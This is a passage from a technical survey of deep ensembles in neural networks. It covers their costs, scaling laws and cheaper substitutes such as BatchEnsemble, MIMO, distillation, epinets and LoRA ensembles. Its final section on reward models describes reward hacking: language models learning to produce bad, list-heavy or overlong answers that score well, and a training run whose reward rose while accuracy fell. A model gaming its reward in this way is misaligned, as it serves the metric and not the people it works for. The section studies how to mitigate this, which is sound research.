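| Training time, one machine per network | 1 run | 1 run |
| Training time, one machine in total | 1 run | 5 runs |
| Stored weights, at four bytes each | 102 MB | 512 MB |
| Computation per image (multiply-adds) | 4.1 billion | 20.5 billion |

The ensemble finishes training as soon as the single network only if it has five times as many machines. A single network could also finish up to five times sooner on five machines by splitting each batch of images among them, but the machines would have to exchange gradients at every step, which ensemble members never do.

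Training takes about as much computation as 350 million predictions, whether for one network or an ensemble of five. A research model that classifies a few thousand test images therefore uses almost all its computation for training, while a busy online service uses most of it for prediction. Members can predict in parallel, so an ensemble of five running on five processors answers almost as quickly as a single network running on one.

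### Budgets of the rival methods

The next table gives the same four costs for the main alternatives. The HMC row uses the 2021 run on ResNet-20, and all other rows use the settings that Ashukha and colleagues chose for a wide residual network on CIFAR images. "Shortest time" is the number of epochs that must run one after another even with unlimited machines.

| Method | Training, epochs | Shortest time, epochs | Stored numbers per weight | Passes per prediction |
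|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 300 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 1,500 | 300 | 5 | 5 |
| MC dropout | 400 | 400 | 1 | 1 per sample |
| Mean-field variational inference | 400 | 400 | 2 | 1 per sample |
| Laplace approximation (K-FAC) | 300, then a fit to the whole dataset | same | 1, plus curvature matrices | 1 per sample |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC (cyclical SGLD) | 50 per three samples | same | 1 per sample | 1 per sample |
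| HMC | 70,248 per sample | same, within each chain | 1 per sample | 1 per sample |

Dropout and variational inference take only a third more training than a single network and store at most twice as many parameters. At prediction time they need no less computation than an ensemble, because every sample requires another full pass through the network. In the 2019 comparison under distribution shift, they used 128 passes per image, while the ensemble used ten.

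The Laplace approximation takes little extra compute in training, but it can take a lot of memory. Its K-FAC version stores two matrices for each layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters and c input and output channels has 9c² weights, while the two matrices have (9c)² + c² = 82c² entries. Because the matrices are symmetric, only about half of these entries need to be stored, but that is still more than four times the number of weights. Applied to every layer of such a network, the method needs about as much memory as an ensemble of five, which is one reason practical versions often apply it only to the last layer. SWAG can also take a lot of memory. With the settings of Ashukha and colleagues, it stores a mean, a variance and 20 directions of variation, or 22 numbers per weight.

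Cyclical SGLD needs about 17 epochs of training to collect each sample, compared with 300 to train each ensemble member. However, it takes more samples than ensemble members to reach the same score, and each sample has to be stored. Ashukha and colleagues also warn that a poor choice of learning rate or cycle length can eliminate the reduction in training.

### What each extra member adds

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derive how quickly the benefit of extra members shrinks. Take one test input, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance, over training runs, of the probability that a network gives to the true class. The average of M members has the same mean and a variance of σ²/M. Expanding the logarithm around μ gives the expected negative log-likelihood for large M:

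$$-\log\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2M}.$$

The first term is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble, and the second is the extra loss of a finite one. In the earlier example, where networks give the true class a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, μ is 0.7 and σ² is 0.04. The formula gives an extra loss of 0.041 for a single network, close to the exact 0.043, and 0.008 for an ensemble of five.

The extra loss is proportional to 1/M, so an ensemble of M networks obtains a fraction 1 − 1/M of the possible gain. This is half with two networks, 80% with five and 90% with ten. In the 2017 ImageNet results, the curve 0.7715 + 0.1875/M, fitted to the scores for one and five networks, closely predicts the scores for the other ensemble sizes.

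| Members | Error (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17 | 0.959 | (used to fit) |
| 2 | 20.46 | 0.867 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 19.71 | 0.836 | 0.834 |
| 5 | 19.10 | 0.809 | (used to fit) |
| 10 | 18.68 | 0.789 | 0.790 |
| Unlimited | – | – | 0.772 |

Going from five networks to ten doubles every resource requirement except training time and lowers the loss by 0.020, compared with 0.150 for going from one to five.

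Lobacheva and colleagues trained image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR and found that the curve held over the whole range of ensemble sizes, with the gain shrinking slightly more slowly than 1/M. A few trained networks were therefore enough to predict the score of a large ensemble. The curve held when they calibrated each member with a temperature before averaging, but calibrating after averaging sometimes made the loss rise as members were added. The possible gain was smaller for the widest residual networks. They suspect those networks needed stronger regularisation, but also mention that wider networks may differ less from one another.

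These returns apply to the averaged forecast. Estimating the members' disagreement takes more networks. If predictions are roughly normally distributed across training runs, a variance estimated from M members has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% with five members, 47% with ten and 20% with 51. Five networks can therefore improve the forecast and still give only a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty for any one input.

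### One wide network or several thin ones

Most benchmarks give an ensemble of M networks M times the resources of the single network. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) instead fixed the total number of weights and divided it among 1, 2, 4, 8 or more networks. The number of weights grows with the square of a network's width, so sixteen networks of a quarter of the usual width take as much memory as one standard network. On CIFAR-100, sixteen thin residual networks reached 82.52% accuracy, against 80.60% for one standard network with the same 36.8 million weights. Multiply-adds also grow with the square of the width, so the computation per prediction was about the same.

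Splitting the budget also helped with VGG image classifiers and with a transformer that translated German into English. It helped at each network's standard size, and in most cases at sizes several times smaller, but it did not help at the smallest budgets. The best number of members, M, and the best size of each member both grew with the budget. The results for calibrated log-likelihood were similar, but the best M was the same or slightly higher.

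Poor settings could have explained the wide network's worse performance, so Chirkova and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and dropout separately for each network size. For the residual networks, they repeated the search with a more careful method. Tuning usually improved the wide network, but the ensemble of smaller networks still performed better. The researchers always tuned for a single network's performance, so the results may understate how well the ensembles could do.

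In *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared ensembles with single networks on accuracy and computation per prediction. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of eight small residual networks and one network four times as wide both reached 95% accuracy, but the ensemble needed 80 million operations per image and the wide network 150 million. Adding members helped less after the first two to four. The researchers also searched automatically for ensembles of different architectures, but ensembles of the best single architecture did better.

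On ImageNet, whether an ensemble was more efficient than a single larger network depended on the size of the networks. Kondratyuk and colleagues used EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered from B0 to B7 in order of size, whose designers had already optimised the balance of accuracy and computation. Two B3 networks together were more accurate than one B4 and used less computation, but ensembles of B0 networks gave a worse balance of accuracy and computation than a single B1. *Wisdom of Committees* (Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to the largest networks and to training, measured in TPU-days.

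| Model | Accuracy (%) | Operations per image (billions) | Training (TPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B7 | 84.1 | 37 | 160 |
| Two B5 | 84.1 | 20.5 | 96 |
| One B6 | 83.7 | 19.1 | 128 |
| One B3 and two B4 | 83.6 | 10.6 | 88 |

For MobileNetV2, a family of much smaller networks, ensembles needed more computation than single networks of similar accuracy. Both papers on computation, like Chirkova and colleagues, connect this pattern to how much a network still gains from being enlarged. B2 uses 1.4 times the computation of B1 and is 0.9 points more accurate, whereas B7 uses 1.9 times the computation of B6 and is only 0.4 points more accurate. Averaging removes errors that vary between training runs but not errors that all the members share, and small networks share many errors. At a fixed budget, an ensemble is therefore more accurate than a single network when its members are already so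 large that enlarging one would help little.

These results mainly concern accuracy and log-likelihood on familiar test images. They show that an ensemble need not use more resources than an equally good single network, but they do not show how the two compare on unfamiliar inputs.

### Calling later members only when needed

An ensemble runs all its members on every input, including easy ones that the first member already gets right. A cascade avoids this. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the procedure for each image is:

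1. Run the first network and take its highest class probability as its confidence.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, stop and return the answer.
3. Otherwise run the next network, average the predictions so far and check again.
4. After the last network, return the average whatever its confidence.

After training all the networks, they chose the thresholds using about 25,000 images held out from the training set, so trying new thresholds requires no further training.

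The cascade that matched B7 consisted of one B3 and three B5 networks. It stopped after the B3 on 67.3% of the images and ran all four networks on only 5.5%. Its accuracy was 84.2%, and it averaged 6.9 billion operations per image, while B7 used 5.4 times as many. On a TPU, the average time to classify one image fell from 126.6 milliseconds with B7 to 23.2 with the cascade. When the chip processed images in batches, the improvement was smaller, from 81 to 280 images per second. At small sizes, where full ensembles used more computation than single networks of similar accuracy, cascades used less. For example, a cascade of two B2 networks used 1.3 billion operations, compared with 1.8 billion for a B3 of similar accuracy.

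A hard image can still require a lot of computation. The cascade that matched B5 averaged 3.4 billion operations but needed 14.2 billion when it ran every network, compared with 10.3 billion for B5. When the search also limited the worst case, it found a cascade that averaged 3.6 billion and never exceeded 9.8 billion. A cascade also runs its networks one after another, so it can't keep its response time short by running them in parallel, as a full ensemble can.

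Cascades have a more serious drawback for uncertainty estimates. An input that leaves after the first network has only one prediction, so there is no disagreement to measure. The decision to stop there also relies on that network's confidence, which is often too high on unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues tested on ordinary ImageNet images with slightly underconfident networks, so their results do not cover overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

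### Four networks in a weather model

Some large systems train each network separately. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a global weather model from Google DeepMind that combines four independently trained networks of about 180 million weights each. Training one network took about three days and 490 TPU-days, or 1,960 TPU-days for all four. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), which covers forecasts over Africa, gives the same number and size of networks.

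Alet and colleagues train four networks to represent epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself, and describe this as applying deep ensembles "informally to approximate Bayesian inference". Each network already produces varied forecasts by feeding a random vector of 32 numbers into its layers. They use this variation to represent aleatoric uncertainty, including the effects of weather details that the input data do not capture. For the Bayesian connection they cite both Wilson and Izmailov, who defend it, and Wild and colleagues, who reject it for plain ensembles.

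A probabilistic weather forecast needs many possible futures in any case, and FGN generates 56 of them, 14 from each of its four networks. A single network produces each future from start to finish, in just under a minute on one chip. Generating all 56 with one network would take the same computation, so the extra networks require more training and storage but no more computation for prediction. The same would hold for any model that already predicts by drawing many samples.

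Training each network separately also adds risk, because any run can go wrong. During validation, Alet and colleagues found that one network sometimes produced unstable forecasts, and they had to replace it with one trained from a different random seed.

The ensemble's contribution is less clear. On the continuous ranked probability score, FGN beat the previous leading model, GenCast, by 6.5% on average. A version of FGN with one network of GenCast's size beat GenCast by 4%. The full model has four members, but it also has larger networks and a shorter time step, so the remaining gain cannot be credited to ensembling alone.

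### Small devices and large language models

On small devices, memory and prediction time matter most, and sampling methods have the same difficulty as ensembles. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, compiled several methods for embedded processors. Ensembles that share everything except the last layer predicted faster than MC dropout and full deep ensembles. For variational inference, Klein replaced repeated sampling with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance through each layer. On ARM processors this was several orders of magnitude faster than naive sampling, which suggests that the number of passes is a larger obstacle than the doubled number of weights.

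Developers of large language models seldom train several from scratch to average them. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so five take 700 GB of fast memory. FGN's four networks together have about a hundredth as many weights as one such model. To average the members' probabilities, the system must also run all five for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates.

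Training is the larger obstacle, since one run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. A developer who can afford five runs could instead train one larger model on more text. Splitting a fixed budget among several image classifiers helped once a single classifier had almost stopped improving with size, but language models have continued to improve with scale. A single larger model is therefore the more likely choice, although the fixed-budget studies did not test models that large. Splitting the budget did help in their only language task, which was translation with a standard network of 39.5 million weights and 160,000 training sentences.

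Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model takes much less compute than training each from scratch, but ensembling helped less in that setting in the earlier benchmarks. Most ensemble work on language models varies only small parts added to a single pretrained network, which also avoids storing full copies.

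## Cheaper substitutes for independent training

Substitutes for independent training all save compute by making ensemble members share the training run, the weights, the prediction step or the pretrained model they start from, which a deep ensemble keeps separate. The more the members share, the more alike they tend to become. Some substitutes still perform well, mainly those that keep the members separate inside one network or train a single network to copy their average prediction. Performance drops most when members share a long stretch of training, as in most ensembles of language models.

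### Members from one training run

Huang and colleagues introduced snapshot ensembles in 2017. They train one network with a learning rate that falls smoothly to almost zero and then jumps back up:

$$\alpha(t)=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,(t\bmod C)}{C}\right)+1\right].$$

Here t is the number of epochs so far, C is the length of a cycle and α₀ is the highest learning rate. As the rate falls, the network settles into a solution, and the procedure saves its weights. The jump back to α₀ pushes the network away from that solution so that it can reach another in the next cycle. A run of 200 epochs with 40-epoch cycles produces five members with the training computation of one network.

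Garipov and colleagues introduced fast geometric ensembling in the same paper that described low-loss paths between solutions. It trains the first network on an ordinary schedule, then runs short learning-rate cycles with a low maximum rate and saves a network from each. Prediction still requires storing and running every saved network, so the method reduces only the training compute.

The learning rates and cycle lengths determine how far apart the members are. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) class fast geometric ensembling as a "local" method, which samples one low-loss region, and snapshot ensembles as "semi-local", but they note that either can behave like the other if these settings change. In Bayesian terms, the geometric members lie close together, much like samples from a Gaussian around one solution. Snapshots can reach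 new basins, but each starts from the previous one, so they are less independent than networks trained from separate random starts.

In the benchmark by Ashukha and colleagues, snapshot ensembles came closest to deep ensembles on CIFAR but soon levelled off on ImageNet, and fast geometric ensembling levelled off early on both. Thuy and Benoit found that snapshot ensembles also fell behind deep ensembles on synthetic images of 17 industrial parts. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) point out in *BatchEnsemble* that transformers need their own learning-rate schedule, which clashes with the cyclic schedules these methods use. The saving in training is therefore well supported for small image datasets but doubtful elsewhere.

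### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix W for each layer and gives member i two short vectors, r and s. The member's weights are

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^{\top},$$

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The product of the two vectors is a rank-one matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has one million shared weights, and each member adds 2,000 numbers. Five members take 1,010,000 numbers, compared with five million for five separate networks.

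No member's full matrix ever has to be written out, because

$$W_i x=r_i\circ\big(W(s_i\circ x)\big).$$

A BatchEnsemble layer scales the inputs by s, multiplies them by the shared matrix and scales the outputs by r. A processor can do this for all members at once by repeating each input M times in the batch. This uses the hardware well, but the large multiplication still happens M times per input. Wen and colleagues reported a threefold speed-up over an ordinary ensemble of four, but Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, measured 2.55 milliseconds per image for four BatchEnsemble members and 2.54 for four separate networks. BatchEnsemble certainly saves memory, but any saving in time depends on whether the chip has idle capacity.

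Wen and colleagues tested ensembles with four members, using a widened ResNet-32. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.31% for one network, 95.94% for BatchEnsemble and 96.30% for separate members. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 78.32%, 80.32% and 81.02%. BatchEnsemble achieved about two thirds to three quarters of the gain from separate members, although it trained for 50% more epochs than the single network.

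Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, where they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs. In the table, disagreement is the epistemic term of the entropy split, and the corrupted images are at the highest intensity.

| Test | One network | BatchEnsemble | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images: negative log-likelihood | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.152 |
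| Clean images: disagreement | – | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted images: negative log-likelihood | 2.545 | 2.357 | 2.054 | 1.682 |
| Corrupted images: disagreement | – | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| House numbers: detection (AUROC) | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.924 |
| House numbers: disagreement | – | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.277 |

In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members made nearly identical predictions, even on kinds of images they had never seen. Their weight vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and the members lay very close together in a single loss basin.

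Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach are a vanishingly small part (a set of measure zero) of those that separate networks can reach. This explains little, because the rank-one form does not force members to be similar. If the vectors start as random plus and minus signs, which Wen and colleagues found gave more variety, two members' weights in a 1,000 by 1,000 layer start out almost orthogonal. Gillis and Trappenberg suggest that the perturbations are small next to the shared weights and that the shared gradient overwhelms them, which fits vectors that start near one better than it fits random signs.

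Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the better 2020 result to larger networks and longer training. Size alone cannot explain it, because Wen and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a single network of the same size. Scarce training data may also have helped. Wen and colleagues found that the members were then about as varied as separate networks, since the weights stay near their different starting points. Thuy and Benoit found that BatchEnsemble matched a deep ensemble in accuracy and uncertainty on their industrial images. The method can therefore work, but users should measure how much the members disagree before relying on it.

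### Several outputs on one network

A still simpler method gives one network several output layers, or heads, on top of shared hidden layers. The heads differ little because, once the shared features are fixed, the loss is convex in each head's weights and, with weight decay, has a single minimum, so all the heads move toward the same solution. Havasi and colleagues found that three heads gave nearly identical predictions on every test image. Separating the members earlier helps, as in TreeNet (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015), where members share the lower layers but have their own upper ones. Klein keeps the heads on one backbone but trains them with a repulsion term that pushes their outputs apart.

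Havasi and colleagues proposed a different solution, the multi-input multi-output network, or MIMO. For three members it works as follows:

1. Widen the input layer to take three images at once, and give the network three heads.
2. In training, draw the three images independently and train each head to label its own image.
3. To predict, feed in three copies of the same image and average the three outputs.

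Each head classifies only one of the three images, so features of the other two don't help it, and the network learns a separate path for each task. The extra inputs and heads add 0.03% more weights and 0.01% more computation per prediction. Havasi and colleagues varied one input at a time in a large residual network and found that almost every internal unit responded to only one input. In a small convolutional network, the three paths ended in separate low-loss regions, whereas three ordinary heads ended in the same one.

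The next table gives their results on CIFAR-100 with that residual network. The thin ensemble is four separately trained networks, each with half the usual number of filters, so together they have about as many weights as one standard network.

| Method (members) | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Same, corrupted images | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.8 | 0.875 | 2.700 | 0.632 |
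| Several heads (3) | 79.5 | 0.834 | 2.339 | 0.636 |
| TreeNet (3) | 80.8 | 0.777 | 2.295 | 0.961 |
| BatchEnsemble (4) | 81.5 | 0.740 | 2.490 | 2.552 |
| MIMO (3) | 82.0 | 0.690 | 2.284 | 0.639 |
| Thin ensemble (4) | 81.5 | 0.694 | 2.190 | 0.823 |
| Deep ensemble (4) | 82.7 | 0.666 | 2.270 | 2.536 |

MIMO obtained 89% of the deep ensemble's gain in log-likelihood with the prediction time of one network. It didn't reduce training, though, because it ran for 250 epochs with each image repeated four times per batch, which is about as much computation as four ordinary training runs. The thin ensemble did nearly as well on clean images and better on corrupted ones, with independent members and far less training. This agrees with the fixed-memory experiments of Chirkova and colleagues, and it makes the thin ensemble the baseline that any weight-sharing method should beat.

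MIMO also needs spare capacity. Its score peaked at two to four members, because each extra path takes capacity from the others. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet could not support even two independent paths, so Havasi and colleagues gave both inputs the same image 60% of the time, which lets the paths share features. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.5%, matching four separate networks. The comparison favors MIMO, which trained for 150 epochs while the separate networks trained for 90. On the industrial images, Thuy and Benoit found that MIMO performed worse than the deep ensemble.

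Packed ensembles run separate members together in one pass. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) uses grouped convolutions, which split a layer's channels into blocks that do not exchange information. An ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Split into four blocks, it has four 250 by 250 matrices, or 250,000 weights. Doubling the width brings the total back to a million, with four members of 500 units each. These members are thin networks that can reach different basins, as other separately initialised networks do.

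In both MIMO and packed ensembles, each member is a smaller network than the original, so in Bayesian terms the average approximates a posterior over smaller networks. That posterior may not predict like the original network's, and none of these experiments compared either posterior with HMC.

### One network that copies the ensemble

Distillation reduces the memory and computation an ensemble needs for prediction, but not for training. After training the members, one trains a single "student" network to output their averaged probabilities, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average p̄ to the student's forecast q. Bucilă and colleagues developed the idea in 2006, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised it in 2015. In the 2015 paper's speech-recognition test, one network classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, an ensemble of ten 61.1% and the distilled network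 60.8%. The student kept most of the ensemble's gain with a tenth of the memory and computation per prediction.

The student loses the members' disagreement. In the earlier example with members at 0.9 and 0.5, it learns only the average, 0.7. Two later methods aim to preserve the disagreement. In 2019, Malinin and colleagues trained the student to output a distribution over forecasts. For these two members, a Beta distribution with parameters 2.975 and 1.275 matches their mean, 0.7, and variance, 0.04. In *Hydra* (2020), Tran and colleagues gave the student one head per member and trained each head to copy its own member, so the heads have different targets.

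Both methods depend on the inputs used for copying. Members that fit their training data mostly agree on it, so a student that sees only those examples learns little about how the members disagree on other inputs. The single-basin experiments of Lion and colleagues give another reason for caution, because copying different members did not increase the gain from averaging the copies.

A distilled student is a single network trained to reproduce the ensemble's averaged prediction, which approximates the Bayesian predictive distribution. It also learns the ensemble's errors. Because it only has to match the average, it matters little which loss basin it settles in. A student saves computation and works well for averaged forecasts on familiar inputs. It is a weaker choice when the task depends on disagreement, such as choosing which examples to label, because it has no separate members to compare.

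### Epinets

An epinet gets the variety from a small additional network instead of from extra members. Osband and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and its prediction has the form

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma_{\text{trained}}(h(x),z)+\sigma_{\text{fixed}}(h(x),z).$$

Here μ is the ordinary network, h(x) is its last hidden features, and z is a random vector that replaces the index of an ensemble member. One small network learns how the prediction should vary with z, and another keeps its random initial weights, like the untrained prior functions in Osband's earlier method. The large network runs once per input and only the small ones run again for each new z, so a hundred draws need little more computation than one.

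Osband and colleagues reported that a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than ensembles of hundreds of networks, with orders of magnitude less computation. Plain ensembles had gained almost nothing over a single network on joint predictions in the Neural Testbed, so this result is little evidence about ordinary log-likelihood. All the draws share one large network, so an epinet describes uncertainty around a single solution. The argument for epinets is based on the prior function, which the Bayesian theory of linear models supports, rather than on the number of basins. Like random network distillation, an epinet measures uncertainty with one fixed and one trained network.

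### Members that start from one pretrained model

In the earlier benchmarks, ensembling helped less when all the members started from one pretrained model. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) and *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) both cite evidence that such members stay in the same basin of the loss landscape. To get more varied members, the 2020 paper selected about 15 networks with different pretraining, fine-tuned each with four learning-rate schedules and drew ensembles from the resulting 60. With few training examples, these ensembles beat ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

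Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured the gap with five ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on labeled ImageNet data and then fine-tuned. The figures are test accuracy in percent.

| Target task | Five from one pretrained model | Snapshots from one model | Star-shaped snapshots | Five separately pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.52 | 97.30 | 97.39 | 97.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.04 | 86.30 | 86.82 |
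| SUN-397 scenes | 62.23 | 63.63 | 64.20 | 64.65 |

In experiments, accuracy did not drop along straight lines between networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, so these networks do lie in one basin. Ordinary snapshot cycles with a high learning rate could leave the basin, but the networks then lost the benefit of pretraining and the whole ensemble got worse. The star-shaped version fine-tunes one network normally and starts every later cycle from it, so members don't drift further away with each cycle. It recovered over half the gap on CIFAR-100 and about four fifths on SUN-397, but it did worse than plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. If the members stay in one basin, their weights can be averaged into a single network, a "model soup", which needs only one pass per prediction. Soups are usually slightly less accurate than the ensemble on familiar data but hold up better under distribution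 shift.

An ensemble whose members share a basin may still be approximately Bayesian here. If we treat pretraining as the source of the prior, much of the posterior may lie near the pretrained weights, and nearby members could represent it. The drop in quality outside the basin gives this some support. Such an ensemble leaves out uncertainty about the pretraining itself.

### How much a language model's members lose by sharing

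Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured that loss. Their measure of variety is the spread, the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. They trained small character-level language models, split each run into branches at different points and gave every branch the remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully independent runs, the fraction of spread lost was close to

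$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445},$$

where b is the length of the shared part and T the full length of training. Members that share only the first 1% lose about 11% of the spread. Sharing half loses about 63%, and by extrapolation, sharing 90% loses about 82%. Variety therefore disappears early, which is bad news for any method that builds its members near the end of one run, including SWAG.

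Training only adapters after the branch reduces the spread between ensemble members further. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune a large language model with limited compute, freezes the weight matrix and trains the product of two thin matrices to add to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer and a rank of 8, an adapter has 16,000 numbers, so five adapters add 80,000 to the shared million. In the tests of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, pairs of adapters that branched 62.5% of the way through training had a quarter to half the spread of pairs that continued training all their weights. Since the law gives those full continuations about 30% of the spread of independently trained networks, the adapters would have roughly 8 to 15%. Even at a rank of half the layer's width, the adapters had less than half the spread of the full continuations.

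Other results for adapter ensembles are better. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), which uses such an ensemble to select training examples, credits the 2024 LoRA-Ensemble method of Mühlematter and colleagues with keeping much of a deep ensemble's accuracy and calibration. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, that work compared adapters with full fine-tuning from a shared model, not from separately pretrained ones. Both findings can hold, because adapters can be a good substitute for an ensemble that has already lost most of its variety.

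Adapter ensembles also compete with methods that need only one training run. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts a probability distribution over the adapter. The method used 0.42 million extra parameters and about 1.2 times the training computation of a standard adapter. On models of 7 to 30 billion weights, it cut calibration error by up to 84% and negative log-likelihood by up to 76%. Much of the improvement in these best cases could come from correcting overconfidence, which temperature scaling also does.

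It is also unclear whether independent pretraining is worth the compute. Across 77 public model checkpoints, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the spread between models falls by about 24 to 37% for every tenfold increase in size. The part of the loss that ensembling cannot remove falls faster, by roughly 42 to 53%, so ensembling removes a growing share of the remaining loss. Even so, most of their ensembles of two or three models had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total weights or training computation. The gap narrowed with size, and they predict that it will eventually reverse, but when it does depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach.

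### Reward models

The most thorough tests of ensembles whose members share pretraining concern reward models. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to raise that score. The language model often learns to give bad answers that score well, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if its members made different mistakes.

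Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five reward models from one pretrained model, with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, supplying the labels and the true scores. They combined the five models' scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the true score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimisation in this setting, but in reinforcement learning these methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

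Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and separated the variety that comes from pretraining from the variety that comes from fine-tuning. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, differing only in the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. On a summarisation task with the largest size, the answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. Sharing the pretraining therefore lost more than half of the gain from using five reward models.

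Ensemble members made the same errors even when they were pretrained separately. About half the answers were lists after training for helpfulness, compared with 8% in the human data, and the summaries doubled in length. Every member gave these features high scores, so the ensemble did too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data, and they expect MC dropout and epinet-like methods to have the same weakness. Coste and colleagues used synthetic labels, which may partly explain their more optimistic conclusions.

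Correlated errors put a ceiling on what extra members can do. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express it as an effective number of members. If J members have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent members. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7, and an unlimited number are worth only two. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the favourable half of the same point: with unbiased reward models, the shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. Members fine-tuned from one base model tend to share errors, and then the ensemble keeps the shared part.

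Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set makes overrating worse. Afrin and Shihab show that the highest-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's averaged error. If each member's error has variance 1, this bound for 64 answers is 2.9 with one member, 2.2 with five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.3 with five members whose errors are independent.

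Disagreement among the members does not reveal an error they all share. If an answer's true quality were lower and every member's error higher by the same amount, the scores would not change. Afrin and Shihab conclude that nobody can detect such errors from the members' scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

Combining different models does not guarantee a reliable reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four models from different developers to train one of them on school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.
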